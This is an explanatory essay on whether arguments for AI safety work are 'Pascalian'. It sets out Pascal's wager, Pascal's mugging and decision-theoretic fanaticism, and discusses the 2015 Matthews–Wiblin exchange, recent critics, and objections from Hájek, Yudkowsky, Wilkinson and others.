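# Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism as objections to AI risk arguments

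## What do critics mean when they call AI risk arguments "Pascalian"?

In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that any positive chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. This argument is called Pascal's wager, and Pascal's name has become a term of criticism in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). People who work on AI safety, meaning research and policy aimed at stopping advanced AI systems from doing grave harm, often argue that such systems could one day kill everyone and that preventing this deserves serious effort now. Some critics reply that this is Pascal's wager. Others call it "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising or threatening something enormous. Advocates reject the comparison, and the discussion often stalls there, partly because the two sides have different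 faults in mind.

The label "Pascalian" covers three complaints, and a good answer to one may not address the others. Some critics mean that the advocate is betting on a payoff that no evidence could test, as Pascal did with heaven. Some mean that anyone who reasons this way can easily be exploited by whoever claims the largest stakes. Others mean that the advocate will act on a tiny probability if the possible outcome is big enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and a few of them don't consider it a fault.

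Even the proper use of the words is in dispute. Ozy Brennan gave an essay the flat title *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. In the entry *Pascal's mugging* (2022), on the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, the editors object that people sometimes apply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence, how to do the most good.)

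### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Most of the arguments under attack rely on expected value: the sum, over an act's possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. If an act can lead to outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and these have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Critics of AI safety work need a better objection than that the bad outcome probably won't happen, since the same is true of the losses people insure their homes against. Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. Without insurance, the owners' expected loss is 0.001 × $400,000, or $400. If the insurer charges $900, the policy loses them $500 on average. But a family with no savings may find losing its home far worse than the rebuilding cost suggests. If spending a dollar from the ordinary budget counts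 as one unit of harm and losing the house counts as 1,000,000, the expected harm of going uninsured is 1,000 units, compared with 900 for the premium. The policy is then worth buying, and people don't call that a Pascal's wager, even though the family has a 99.9% chance of getting nothing for its money.

The insurer can take its 1 in 1,000 from fire records, but nobody has such records for AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, whereas no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI to base an estimate on. People instead offer a credence, which is how probable they take a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence can rest on data, a theory, or a hunch.

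People in this debate often give high probabilities. According to Pinker's sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% for the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, and they may be right. But showing that a 10% estimate is unreliable does not show that anybody is acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance.

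Alexander and Hubinger are talking about extinction. Writers on the subject often use the wider term "existential catastrophe", which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Two probabilities matter here, and people often confuse them. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody takes the action in question. The difference made is the amount by which the action changes that probability. Suppose a town of 10,000 people sits behind an old levee, with a 10% chance this decade of a flood that would drown them all. A volunteer spends a weekend piling up sandbags and reduces the risk to 9.99%. The baseline risk is 10%, and the difference made is only 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, but across 10,000 people that amounts to one expected life saved. Rebuilding the levee might cut the risk to 1%, a difference of nine percentage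 points and 900 expected lives, against the same baseline. If the levee can't be repaired, the baseline risk could be 100% while the difference anyone can make is zero.

A critic who says that AI safety work depends on a tiny probability may mean that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Or the critic may grant that a catastrophe is fairly likely but doubt that one more researcher or donation will change anything. An advocate who responds by repeating that the risk is 10% does not address the second doubt.

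Even careful writers can be unclear about which quantity they mean. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This works if the difference made is 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of some eight billion people is about eight million. If the 0.1% meant a thousandth of a 10% baseline risk, the difference made would be only 0.01 percentage points, and the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000.

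### The exchange of 2015

The Pascalian charge reached a wide audience in August 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote about an effective altruism conference for the news site Vox. NextBillion carried the piece as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). The conference was held at a Google campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August, and Matthews, who sympathised with the movement, left worried. The reply *Effective altruism is a big tent* quotes his complaint that a movement once devoted mostly to global poverty was becoming one that paid for computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. His explanation was partly that the dominance of white men from the technology industry was skewing the movement's priorities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015).

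That objection is about who makes the argument, and it would be just as strong or weak if AI were certain to be dangerous. His other objection was to the argument itself. In a passage that Matt Ball (2021) reproduces in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, he says that when he raised doubts at the conference, the usual answer was that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk outweighs the fight against poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future.

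That number, a 1 followed by 52 zeros, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It assumes that humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers. Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quotes Matthews's account of the estimate, including Bostrom's suggestion that one might give it only a 1% chance of being correct. This discount makes almost no difference, because it still leaves 10^50 expected lives. An act that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive.

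Matthews replied that the same logic could defend almost anything. He imagined a wizard who asks for a little money to stop humanity from going extinct, and he called the problem Pascal's mugging. His objection combines two of the three complaints. With 10^52 people at stake, a minute probability outweighs everything else, which is the complaint about fanaticism. The wizard example shows that a person who accepts such reasoning will pay anybody with a big enough story, which is the complaint about exploitation.

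Some readers also took from the article that nobody in 2015 had the evidence to say whether a given donation had a 10^-15 or a 10^-50 chance of preventing extinction. With 10^52 lives at stake, the first probability gives 10^37 expected lives saved and the second gives 100. At 10^-60, the donation is worth practically nothing. If no evidence favours one of these probabilities over the others, the conclusion that AI safety beats poverty relief depends on which exponent someone picks.

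*A response to Matthews on AI risk* soon accused him of factual errors and thin background research that undermined major parts of his case. In another reply, on 15 December 2015, Robert Wiblin, a prominent effective altruist, argued on the movement's forum that calling AI safety research a Pascal's mugging is not a strong response. He wrote that most people who do the work think their chance of affecting the outcome is small in the way that a voter's chance of swinging an election is.

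In a sample calculation, he assumed a 10% chance that humanity will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, within 100 years, and a 30% chance that working harder and earlier would solve the safety problem. He guessed that a team of five suitable people who started immediately and worked on the problem for their whole careers might contribute a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. He checked this guess against the size of the field, which was so small in 2015 that five more people would have increased the total effort by a fifth. Multiplying 10% by 0.3% gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the decisive improvement, or 0.006% per member, roughly 1 in 17,000.

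The argument does not require 10^52 future people. If one adds the assumption that an unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone, and counts only the roughly 7.4 billion people alive in 2015, each researcher's share is still about 440,000 expected lives. Wiblin accepted that critics might think the inputs wildly optimistic, think that nobody can tell whether early work helps or harms, or prefer to wait until the problem is clearer. He wanted them to argue these points with evidence and to stop using "Pascal's mugging" as a quick dismissal.

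Some commenters were not persuaded. One asked whether the mugging charge wasn't the only possible response to Bostrom-style arguments, which made up most of the arguments they heard for work on existential risk. Another described a frustrating pattern in which a group leads with one argument, meets an objection to it, and then complains that the objection doesn't address its other arguments. A defender of the research conceded that people, including Bostrom, had made the vast-stakes argument, but urged critics to examine the strongest case for the work before dismissing it. A commenter replied that the vast-stakes argument is in one sense the strongest, because it has the strongest implications, even though it is not the most secure.

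This seems right. If Wiblin's result is divided by a thousand, a career in AI safety saves 440 expected lives, which is admirable but has to compete with plenty of other good causes. If 10^52 is divided by a trillion trillion, 10^28 people are left, so the argument is barely weaker. Advocates who want AI safety to outrank every other cause on almost any assumptions need an argument that strong, and critics can fairly object to it. But a successful objection to it would not refute Wiblin, whose numbers critics would have to dispute one at a time.

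### The label in 2026

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow gave the charge a different meaning in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). He had appeared on a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs LawZero, an initiative to develop AI as a safe and auditable public good. Bengio insisted several times that it was wildly irresponsible to take no precautions when superhuman AI might do terrible things. This struck Doctorow as "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager", and he objected, "how do you know when you've lost?"

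Doctorow estimates that people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a godlike machine. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants another two or three trillion. Elon Musk talks of taking apart the planets to surround the sun with solar collectors. Doctorow asks why the believers would stop at one sun if all that fails too.

Doctorow's complaint is that the payoff is untestable, because no result would ever count against the bet. He can hardly mean that Bengio is betting on a long shot, because he describes Bengio as very certain that superhuman AI is coming. But his examples all concern money spent on *building* AI. Bengio is making a different bet, because he wants safeguards in case the builders succeed. Doctorow ends by saying he will gladly help build international digital public goods of the kind Bengio wants, because he thinks the world needs them now to escape the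 control of large American technology companies.

Other writers use the wager more loosely. The New Republic's 2026 review of Robert Wright's book *The God Test* uses it as shorthand for the idea that it is better to bet on the divine than against it, with a future AI as the divinity. This usage does not depend on how probable such an AI is.

Critics can also object to fanaticism without mentioning Pascal. Homeland Security News Wire's autumn 2026 article *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once human extinction enters a risk calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it becomes tolerable. It proposes establishing the probability separately from the severity, as physicists did during the Second World War when they asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, and went ahead with the first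 test three years later. This remedy assumes that evidence can settle at least some claims about extinction, which Doctorow doubts in the case of AI.

Some critics refuse to argue over probabilities at all. Philip Ball thinks that debating them misses the real counter-argument to the warnings, which is about how the warnings are framed. He thinks the AI industry has imposed this framing on everyone else. He could be right about that whether or not any argument for AI safety work is Pascalian.

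## What is wrong with Pascal's wager?

Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but he argued that people should bet on God anyway because it is the better bet. He never finished writing the argument up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who describes two pieces of paper with handwriting going in all directions, full of erasures and afterthoughts. Philosophers have had to reconstruct the reasoning, and most now do it as follows.

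### The argument step by step

God either exists or doesn't, and a person either wagers for God or doesn't. Wagering for God means taking up a way of life that fosters belief, and keeping to it until death. Anyone who declines to choose has wagered against. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
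| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The symbol ∞ stands for the infinite value of salvation, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers. Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect, which suggests that the unbeliever's fate, f₂, is a finite loss. Some readers think he meant it to be infinitely bad.

The first premise is the table. The second is that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability, and the third is that a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected value. Pascal stated a version of this rule for gamblers, in which the ratio of the possible gain to the stake should equal the ratio of the chance of losing to the chance of winning. If a ticket has a 1 in 4 chance of paying $100, the fair price is $25, because the buyer then risks $25 to gain $75 and is three times as likely to lose as to win. The ticket's expected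 value, the probability times the prize, is also $25.

Now suppose that a life free of religious duties is worth 100 units, a pious life is worth 90, and a person who wagers against a God who does exist ends up with 20. If the probability of God is 1 in 2, the expected values are:

- Wager for God: ½ × ∞ + ½ × 90 = ∞
- Wager against God: ½ × 20 + ½ × 100 = 60

If the probability that God exists is one in a trillion, wagering against God is worth almost 100. Wagering for God is worth almost 90 plus a trillionth of infinity, which is still infinite. Wagering for God is still better by an infinite margin, so evidence that cuts the probability of God from a half to a trillionth makes no difference to what the person should do. The Philosophers' Magazine notes that most versions of the argument proceed without assessing the evidence for or against God.

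If the prize were finite, the evidence for God's existence would affect which wager is better. Suppose salvation were worth a million units. At even odds, wagering for God would be worth 500,045, far more than the 60 from wagering against. If the probability that God exists were 1 in a trillion, wagering for God would be worth only about 90, and the person should wager against. Wagering for God becomes the better choice at a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

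A person can escape Pascal's conclusion by giving God a probability of exactly zero, since zero times infinity is zero. Defenders of the wager reply that only contradictions deserve a zero, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts there. A person can also decline to assign any probability, even one half, on the ground that reason can decide nothing here, as Pascal himself says. Without a probability to multiply by infinity, the calculation cannot start. This seems a better escape than assigning zero, because it admits ignorance instead of claiming certainty that God does not exist.

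### Why the wager does not need a low probability

Pascal's passage contains several arguments, though people often assume he was recommending a long shot. The argument in the table is the third. The first uses no probabilities. Pascal says that if you win you gain everything, and if you lose you lose nothing, so you should bet without hesitation. He then imagines an opponent who replies that he may be wagering too much. The opponent has a point, since a believer in a godless world has given up some worldly pleasures for nothing.

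Pascal's second argument assumes that gain and loss are equally likely. Staking one life on an even chance of two would be a fair bet, and on an even chance of three a good one, because half of three is more than one. An even chance of an eternity of happy life must then be a better bet still. Hacking calls the assumption of even odds "a monstrous premiss", and many of Pascal's readers would put the probability that God exists much lower or higher.

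The third argument drops the assumption of equal odds, because an infinite prize makes the exact odds irrelevant. But Pascal soon slips back into talking of equal risks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out. The inconsistency doesn't seem to have troubled him, and it didn't need to, since the argument works as well with a probability of 50% as with one in a trillion.

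### Other gods

The most familiar objection is that the wager's decision table leaves out other possible gods. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes the eighteenth-century French philosopher Denis Diderot as remarking that an imam could reason just as well this way. J. L. Mackie later added Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile showed that there is no end to the possible gods, because for any number one can imagine a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else.

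Adding rival religions to the wager does not by itself justify unbelief, however. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers a decision table with two possible gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected value, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but unbelief has only finite value and is still worse than either.

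To counter the wager, the unbeliever needs a possible god who rewards unbelief. Duncan adds one who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. Michael Martin proposed a "perverse master" who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't. If such a being has any positive probability, unbelief also has infinite expected value, and belief loses the advantage Pascal claimed for it.

Defenders of the wager reply, with good reason, that the two possibilities need not cancel out. Duncan imagines an urn that holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. You can have a ticket that wins if someone draws a black marble or a ticket that wins if they draw the white one, and the prize is infinite happiness. Both tickets have infinite expected value, but it would be absurd to be indifferent between them. If probabilities still matter when the prizes are infinite, the perverse god cancels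 out Pascal's God only when the two are equally likely.

There is no obvious reason why a Christian god and an anti-Christian god should be equally probable. *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that an anti-Christian god takes longer to describe, because the description must include all of Christianity plus something extra. There is also a great deal of evidence to weigh. For example, billions of people have accepted the Christian message, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were exactly as probable under a god who wanted them to accept it as under one who wanted to trap them.

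Even a small imbalance is enough for Pascal. Duncan replaces infinity with H, a finite number as large as anyone cares to make it. Write p_C for the probability of a god who saves only Christians and p_S for the probability of one who saves only sceptics. Christian belief then has the higher expected value whenever

p_C − p_S > f/H

where f is a finite number that sums up the worldly gains and losses. As H grows, f/H shrinks towards zero, so for practical purposes Christian belief wins whenever p_C is greater than p_S.

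Duncan still thinks that the objection succeeds in a more modest form. He considers scripture evidence for the Christian god, though very weak evidence. But the wager is addressed to people who lack sufficient evidence for God. Duncan thinks a god who withheld that evidence and then rewarded people for not believing without it would be unjust, but less unjust than a god who withheld it and then excluded them for not believing. He doubts that anyone can weigh these considerations finely enough to say which god is more probable, and concludes that the wager does not settle whether to believe in God.

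This relies on Duncan's low opinion of scripture, which many Christians would reject. And if an eternity depends on which of two small probabilities is larger, an unbeliever seems to have good reason to put a good deal of effort into finding out. *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* makes a similar point about the value of further research into religion. The many-gods objection shows that Pascal cannot ignore the evidence altogether, because he needs some of it to choose between gods, but it does not show that the evidence is equally balanced between them.

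### Tossing a coin over God

A different objection grants Pascal everything in his table, with only one God to consider. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Alan Hájek, the philosopher who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, asks us to imagine a person who tosses a fair coin, wagers for God if it lands heads, and wagers against God if it lands tails. The expected value of this plan is

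½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞

which is exactly as high as the expected value of wagering for God outright. The same goes for someone who will wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a ticket wins a lottery with a million entries.

Suppose you don't toss a coin to decide whether to wager for God, but just stop thinking about religion and go for a beer. There is still some chance, however slight, that you will end up wagering for God, and a slight chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. Hájek thinks that this holds for practically anything a person might do, including worshipping the devil. If so, all acts have the same expected value, and a rule of picking the act with the highest expected value can't help anyone choose between them. The argument fails because of the same property that made it powerful, which is that multiplying infinity by any positive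 probability gives infinity.

The natural reply is to add a tie-breaker. George Schlesinger proposed that when several acts have infinite expected value, a rational person should choose the one most likely to win the prize. Wagering for God outright is then better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God. Hájek finds the principle plausible at first sight but points out that Pascal never states it, so Pascal's own argument remains invalid. Roy Sorensen objected that the principle is ad hoc, though Paul Bartha has since developed a version of decision theory that supports it.

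One can also replace ∞ with an infinite number that gets smaller when halved. Mathematicians have constructed such numbers, and they let outright belief beat the coin toss while still outweighing any worldly good. But these numbers also get bigger when one is added, whereas Pascal says that adding one to infinity adds nothing. He believed that salvation was the best thing possible, and a reward that could be one unit better is not the best possible. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* describes a reply that Elizabeth Jackson has defended with a colleague. She finds it more plausible that a 0.9 chance of infinite value beats a 0.1 chance than that salvation is the best thing possible, so if one of these claims has to be given up, she would give up Pascal's claim about salvation.

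Hájek has shown that the wager fails as written, but it works with the sensible extra premise that a better chance of the infinite prize makes an act better. Adding this premise seems a minor change for anyone who cares more about the argument than about Pascal. However, the defender then also has to argue about how probable Pascal's God is relative to the perverse god. Evidence about whether any god exists still makes no difference, provided it leaves that relative probability unchanged.

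### Can anything have infinite value?

Other critics reject the infinite value that Pascal assigns to believing in God if God exists. They say that infinite value makes no sense, or that a human could enjoy an infinite reward only to a finite degree.

A more technical version of the complaint is that infinite value violates continuity, an assumption of the classic versions of expected value theory. Suppose you prefer salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between salvation and nothing to be exactly as good to you as the dollar. Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that sets the probability of salvation. As you turn it down from 1, you prefer the gamble at every setting above zero, even one in a trillion, and the dollar at zero, so no setting makes the two equally good. This is awkward for Pascal because his third premise relies on expected value theory.

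A defender can deny that rational people must have continuous preferences, as Hájek has argued elsewhere, or can make the reward finite. The wager is addressed to a finite number of people, so some positive probability is the lowest that any of them assigns to God's existence. If that is 1 in a trillion, and a pious life requires giving up ten units of worldly happiness as in the earlier example, a reward of a little over ten trillion units is enough to persuade them all. This version satisfies continuity and avoids Hájek's coin-toss objection, since half of ten trillion is less than ten trillion, but it also starts to resemble the mugger's offer.

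Replacing the infinite prize with a huge finite one keeps much of what was suspicious about Pascal's wager. The defender has chosen a prize large enough to justify the bet at whatever probability the audience might name. If a new sceptic put the probability at 1 in a quadrillion, the defender would presumably raise the prize a thousandfold.

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

In his 2009 post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", complains that people have learned to recognise the wager by the wrong feature. He had said over lunch that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake, and somebody asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He had often heard the same question about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can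 revive them. A supporter says that it might give them a thousand more years of life, and the other person replies "Pascal's wager".

Yudkowsky argues that Pascal's wager fails because the Christian God is very improbable and because other possibilities, just as improbable, offer opposite payoffs for the same act, not because the prize is so large. He calls the probability "exponentially tiny" in the complexity of the Christian God. The idea is that each yes-or-no detail added to a hypothesis roughly halves its probability before one looks at any evidence, so forty such details would reduce it to about 1 in a trillion.

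He thinks that critics of cryonics hear that the payoff is large, infer that the argument would work even at a tiny probability, conclude that the probability *is* tiny, and stop thinking about it. That conclusion does not follow. A person offered a million dollars for a one-dollar ticket can see that buying it would be worthwhile at odds of 1 in 100,000, but cannot infer the actual odds from that.

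Yudkowsky is right about this mistake, but his account of the wager itself is incomplete. Hájek's objection holds even if the probability that God exists is one half, because tossing a coin to decide whether to believe would still have infinite expected value. It also holds without rival gods, since Hájek's table contains only one god. Pascal's argument would therefore still be invalid without the two faults that Yudkowsky names. A commenter on *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* reached a related conclusion by introspection. He wrote that the wager would still strike him as a bad deal even if a superintelligent source guaranteed that there was either the Catholic God or no god, so it would be dishonest to say that rival gods were his reason for refusing.

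Hájek's objection applies only to infinite prizes. A thousand years of life is finite, so a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to sign up for cryonics gets half the expected benefit of signing up. For finite bets, Yudkowsky's questions are more useful than Hájek's. He asks how probable the payoff is and whether anything equally probable favors the opposite choice.

His lunchtime example is less secure. Yudkowsky argues that an infinite future is a real possibility because we may have much more physics to discover and many simple physical laws would permit it. He may be right about the probability, but his claim that losing such a future outweighs all finite mistakes relies on the same multiplication as Pascal's. Any act that leaves some chance of an infinite future has infinite expected value, so Yudkowsky would need to add something like Schlesinger's tie-breaker. Later in the post,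 he concedes that the wager is a serious problem for some formal ways of assigning probabilities, because the possible payoffs grow much faster than the probabilities shrink.

### What makes another bet like Pascal's

The clearest sign of a flawed wager is a verdict that does not respond to evidence. Neither a large prize nor a small probability is enough to show a flaw. A critic can test the verdict by asking the bettor how low the probability would have to fall before they stopped betting. With the million-unit version of heaven, the threshold was about 1 in 100,000. Pascal would stop only at zero. Someone who keeps enlarging the prize whenever the probability falls has no threshold above zero either, even if every number they use is finite.

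Pascal's bettors also have to act before anyone can check the payoff. They find out after death, if at all, and waiting counts as a bet against God. Many ordinary decisions are like this to some degree. A family on the coast may have to leave before it knows whether a hurricane will hit, but it can look at the forecast, and a change in the storm's track can change what it ought to do. The wartime physicists who worried that an atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere were in a better position still, because they could do the calculation before the test.

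The remaining feature is a rival claim that supports the opposite act equally well. The support must be equal because anyone can invent a story in which a sensible precaution backfires. A homeowner could imagine that buying fire insurance will somehow cause a fire, but fire records contain no evidence for that story, so it is no reason to cancel the policy. If the evidence that insurance causes fires were as strong as the case for buying it, the homeowner would be in the position that Diderot described.

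None of these features is the same as a low probability, and people who use the word "Pascalian" often confuse untestable claims with improbable ones. The claim that a particular ticket will win a lottery with a million entries is very improbable, but anybody can test it by waiting for the draw. If a sailor tossed a coin overboard in 1650 and nobody saw how it landed on the seabed, the probability that it landed heads is one half, but no one will ever know whether it did. Pascal likewise compares God's existence to a coin that comes down heads or tails at the far end of an infinite distance.

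Calling a bet improbable and calling it untestable therefore require different evidence. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky says that he rejects the wager in all its forms on practical grounds, because people who build their lives around winning an enormous prize at odds of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly fail. This objection to improbable bets applies to a teenager who stakes everything on becoming a film star, even though the odds of that are easy to look up, and it would not apply to Pascal's wager at even odds. A critic who calls a bet untestable has to show that nothing anyone could observe before acting would make the payoff more or less likely. Whether claims about AI are untestable in this sense depends on what people can observe about AI, not on how high or low they estimate the risk to be.

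## What is fanaticism, and is it a mistake?

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a gamble with any chance of paying off, however small, is better than a given sure good if the payoff is large enough. For example, if fanaticism is true, some finite payoff is so large that a 1 in a trillion chance of it is better than saving one life for certain. More generally, for every finite value v and every probability ε greater than zero, there is a finite value V such that a gamble that pays V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than having v for sure.

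Expected value maximisation implies this view if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. The gamble has an expected value of ε × V, so it beats the sure good whenever V is greater than v/ε. For example, a 1 in a trillion chance of saving more than a trillion lives beats saving one life for certain. You could avoid this conclusion by denying that any outcome is worth that much, but that is hard if you think each life saved counts as much as the one before, since the number of lives could always be larger.

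Fanaticism is a property of a rule for ranking gambles, so no single bet can show that the bettor is a fanatic. Someone who takes 1 in a million risks seriously but ignores anything below 1 in a quadrillion will act on many small probabilities without being a fanatic, because no payoff will move them once the probability is low enough. An expected value maximiser with no upper limit on value is a fanatic even if they only ever face safe choices.

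Kowalczyk points out in *Saving Fanaticism* that Nick Bostrom first used the word for the view that any chance of an infinite good beats any finite good. That version is close to Pascal's wager. Most philosophers who discuss fanaticism now mean the finite version, whose definition doesn't mention infinity.

### Dyson's Wager

*In defense of fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2020) describes a hypothetical donor with $2,000 to give away. One charity distributes bed nets and would certainly use the money to prevent one death from malaria. The other researches how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run blissful human minds indefinitely. There is a tiny chance that donating to the research would bring this about. Wilkinson calls the case Dyson's Wager,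 after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first proposed computing with positronium.

In the original story the prize is infinitely many lives, but Wilkinson notes that a large enough finite number would have the same effect. Suppose the research has a 1 in 10^100 chance of success, and success would create 10^110 good lives. The expected value of the research is then ten billion lives, while that of the bed nets is one. An expected value maximiser will fund the research and let somebody die of malaria, almost certainly for nothing. Hájek's coin-toss objection to Pascal doesn't apply, because the prize is finite. Nobody is deceiving the donor either, since the estimate could come from the donor's own careful reading of the physics.

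Wilkinson admits that his own intuition rejects this verdict, but he doesn't trust the intuition. He cites experiments in which people handled small probabilities badly. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and some wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

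These experiments show that people round 1% down to zero, which is foolish because things with a 1% chance happen all the time. They don't show that rounding down 1 in 10^100 is foolish. A person could stop rounding down 1%, buy the insurance, and still think the positronium donor was making a terrible mistake.

Kowalczyk has a kinder explanation of the unease. If a reliable expert tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, the donation saves 1.25 expected lives, which is slightly better than saving one person for sure. But even a very good estimate has a margin of error. If the expert could be wrong by 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the donation saves between 0.25 and 2.25 expected lives, and you can't tell whether it beats the sure thing. So people can be right to distrust a particular fanatical verdict even if fanaticism is true.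 This reason for distrust would disappear if the prize were a thousand times larger, because the range would then run from 250 to 2,250 expected lives, and the donation would be better than the sure thing even at the low end.

Bradley Monton, a philosopher who rejects fanaticism, objects that people live only once. One standard reason to maximise expected value is that average winnings tend towards the expected value over many repetitions. But nobody lives long enough to repeat a bet at odds of 1 in 10^100 often enough for that to happen. Wilkinson replies that this is a good objection when you are looking after your own life but a weaker one in morality, since how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. That seems optimistic for Dyson's Wager, because even if a hundred billion people each took a billion such bets, the chance that at least one would succeed is about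 1 in 10^80. Wilkinson adds that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, and his reply seems to depend on something like that.

### Two hundred good trades

The simplest positive argument for fanaticism starts with a certain good and improves it a little at a time. Suppose you can save one life for certain, and somebody offers you a 90% chance of saving ten people instead. Most people would accept. The next offer again multiplies the number of lives by ten and reduces the probability by a tenth, which gives you an 81% chance of saving a hundred people. The offers continue on the same terms.

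| Trades accepted | Probability of saving anyone | Lives saved if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 |
| 2 | 81% | 100 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 billion |
| 100 | about 1 in 38,000 | 10^100 |
| 200 | about 7 in 10 billion | 10^200 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, since it multiplies the expected number of lives saved by nine. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A), the last gamble must be better than the first. But the last gamble will almost certainly save nobody. Further trades can make the probability of saving anyone as small as we like, so the argument leads to fanaticism.

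A reader who thinks a tenth is too much to give up can take smaller steps. Wilkinson cuts the probability by only one part in a million at each step, and his first two prizes are 10^10 lives and 10 to the power of 10^10 lives. Reaching a probability of 7 in 10 billion then takes about 21 million trades, and it is even harder to pick which one to refuse.

Wilkinson traces this argument to Nick Beckstead, who later developed it with Teruji Thomas in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to rank gambles must be reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless theory, such as unlimited expected value maximisation, recommends every trade and so ends up favouring the long shot.

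A timid theory refuses to trade at some point, no matter how much larger the next prize is. Suppose you ignore every probability below 1 in 1,000. You will make the first 65 trades, which leave you with a chance of about 1.06 in 1,000 of saving 10^65 people. You will refuse the 66th, even if the prize were every life that could ever exist, because it would take your chance down to about 0.96 in 1,000.

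Under an intransitive theory, each trade is an improvement, but the one certain life is still better than the final gamble. Someone who followed the theory could make 200 trades, swap the final gamble for the certain life they started with, and then start the same trades again.

Wilkinson doesn't think the argument is decisive. If you find it easier to believe that one of the trades is bad than to believe in fanaticism, you can refuse one. You don't need to know which one, because the threshold might be vague. The arguments that follow are meant to make refusing look worse.

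### The captain and the two islands

Kowalczyk defends a fanaticism that applies only to saving lives. He argues for it without trading off how good something is for a person against how likely they are to get it. In his example, a volcano is about to destroy two islands, and you are the captain of the only rescue boat. You only have time to try for one island. You would certainly reach the small one, but the sea around the large one is rarely calm enough for you to get there.

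In Kowalczyk's first example, one person is on the small island, four are on the large one, and you have a 1 in 3 chance of reaching the large one. Suppose you have a list of all five people but don't remember who is where. If you head for the small island, each person has a 1 in 5 (3 in 15) chance of being saved. If you head for the large island, each person has a 4 in 5 chance of being there and you have a 1 in 3 chance of arriving, so each has a 4 in 15 chance of being saved. The large island is the better choice because it gives all five people a better chance. Now suppose you find your address book and learn who is where. You are still choosing between saving one person for certain and a 1 in 3 chance of saving four. If it doesn't matter morally *which* people survive, the large island should still be the better choice.

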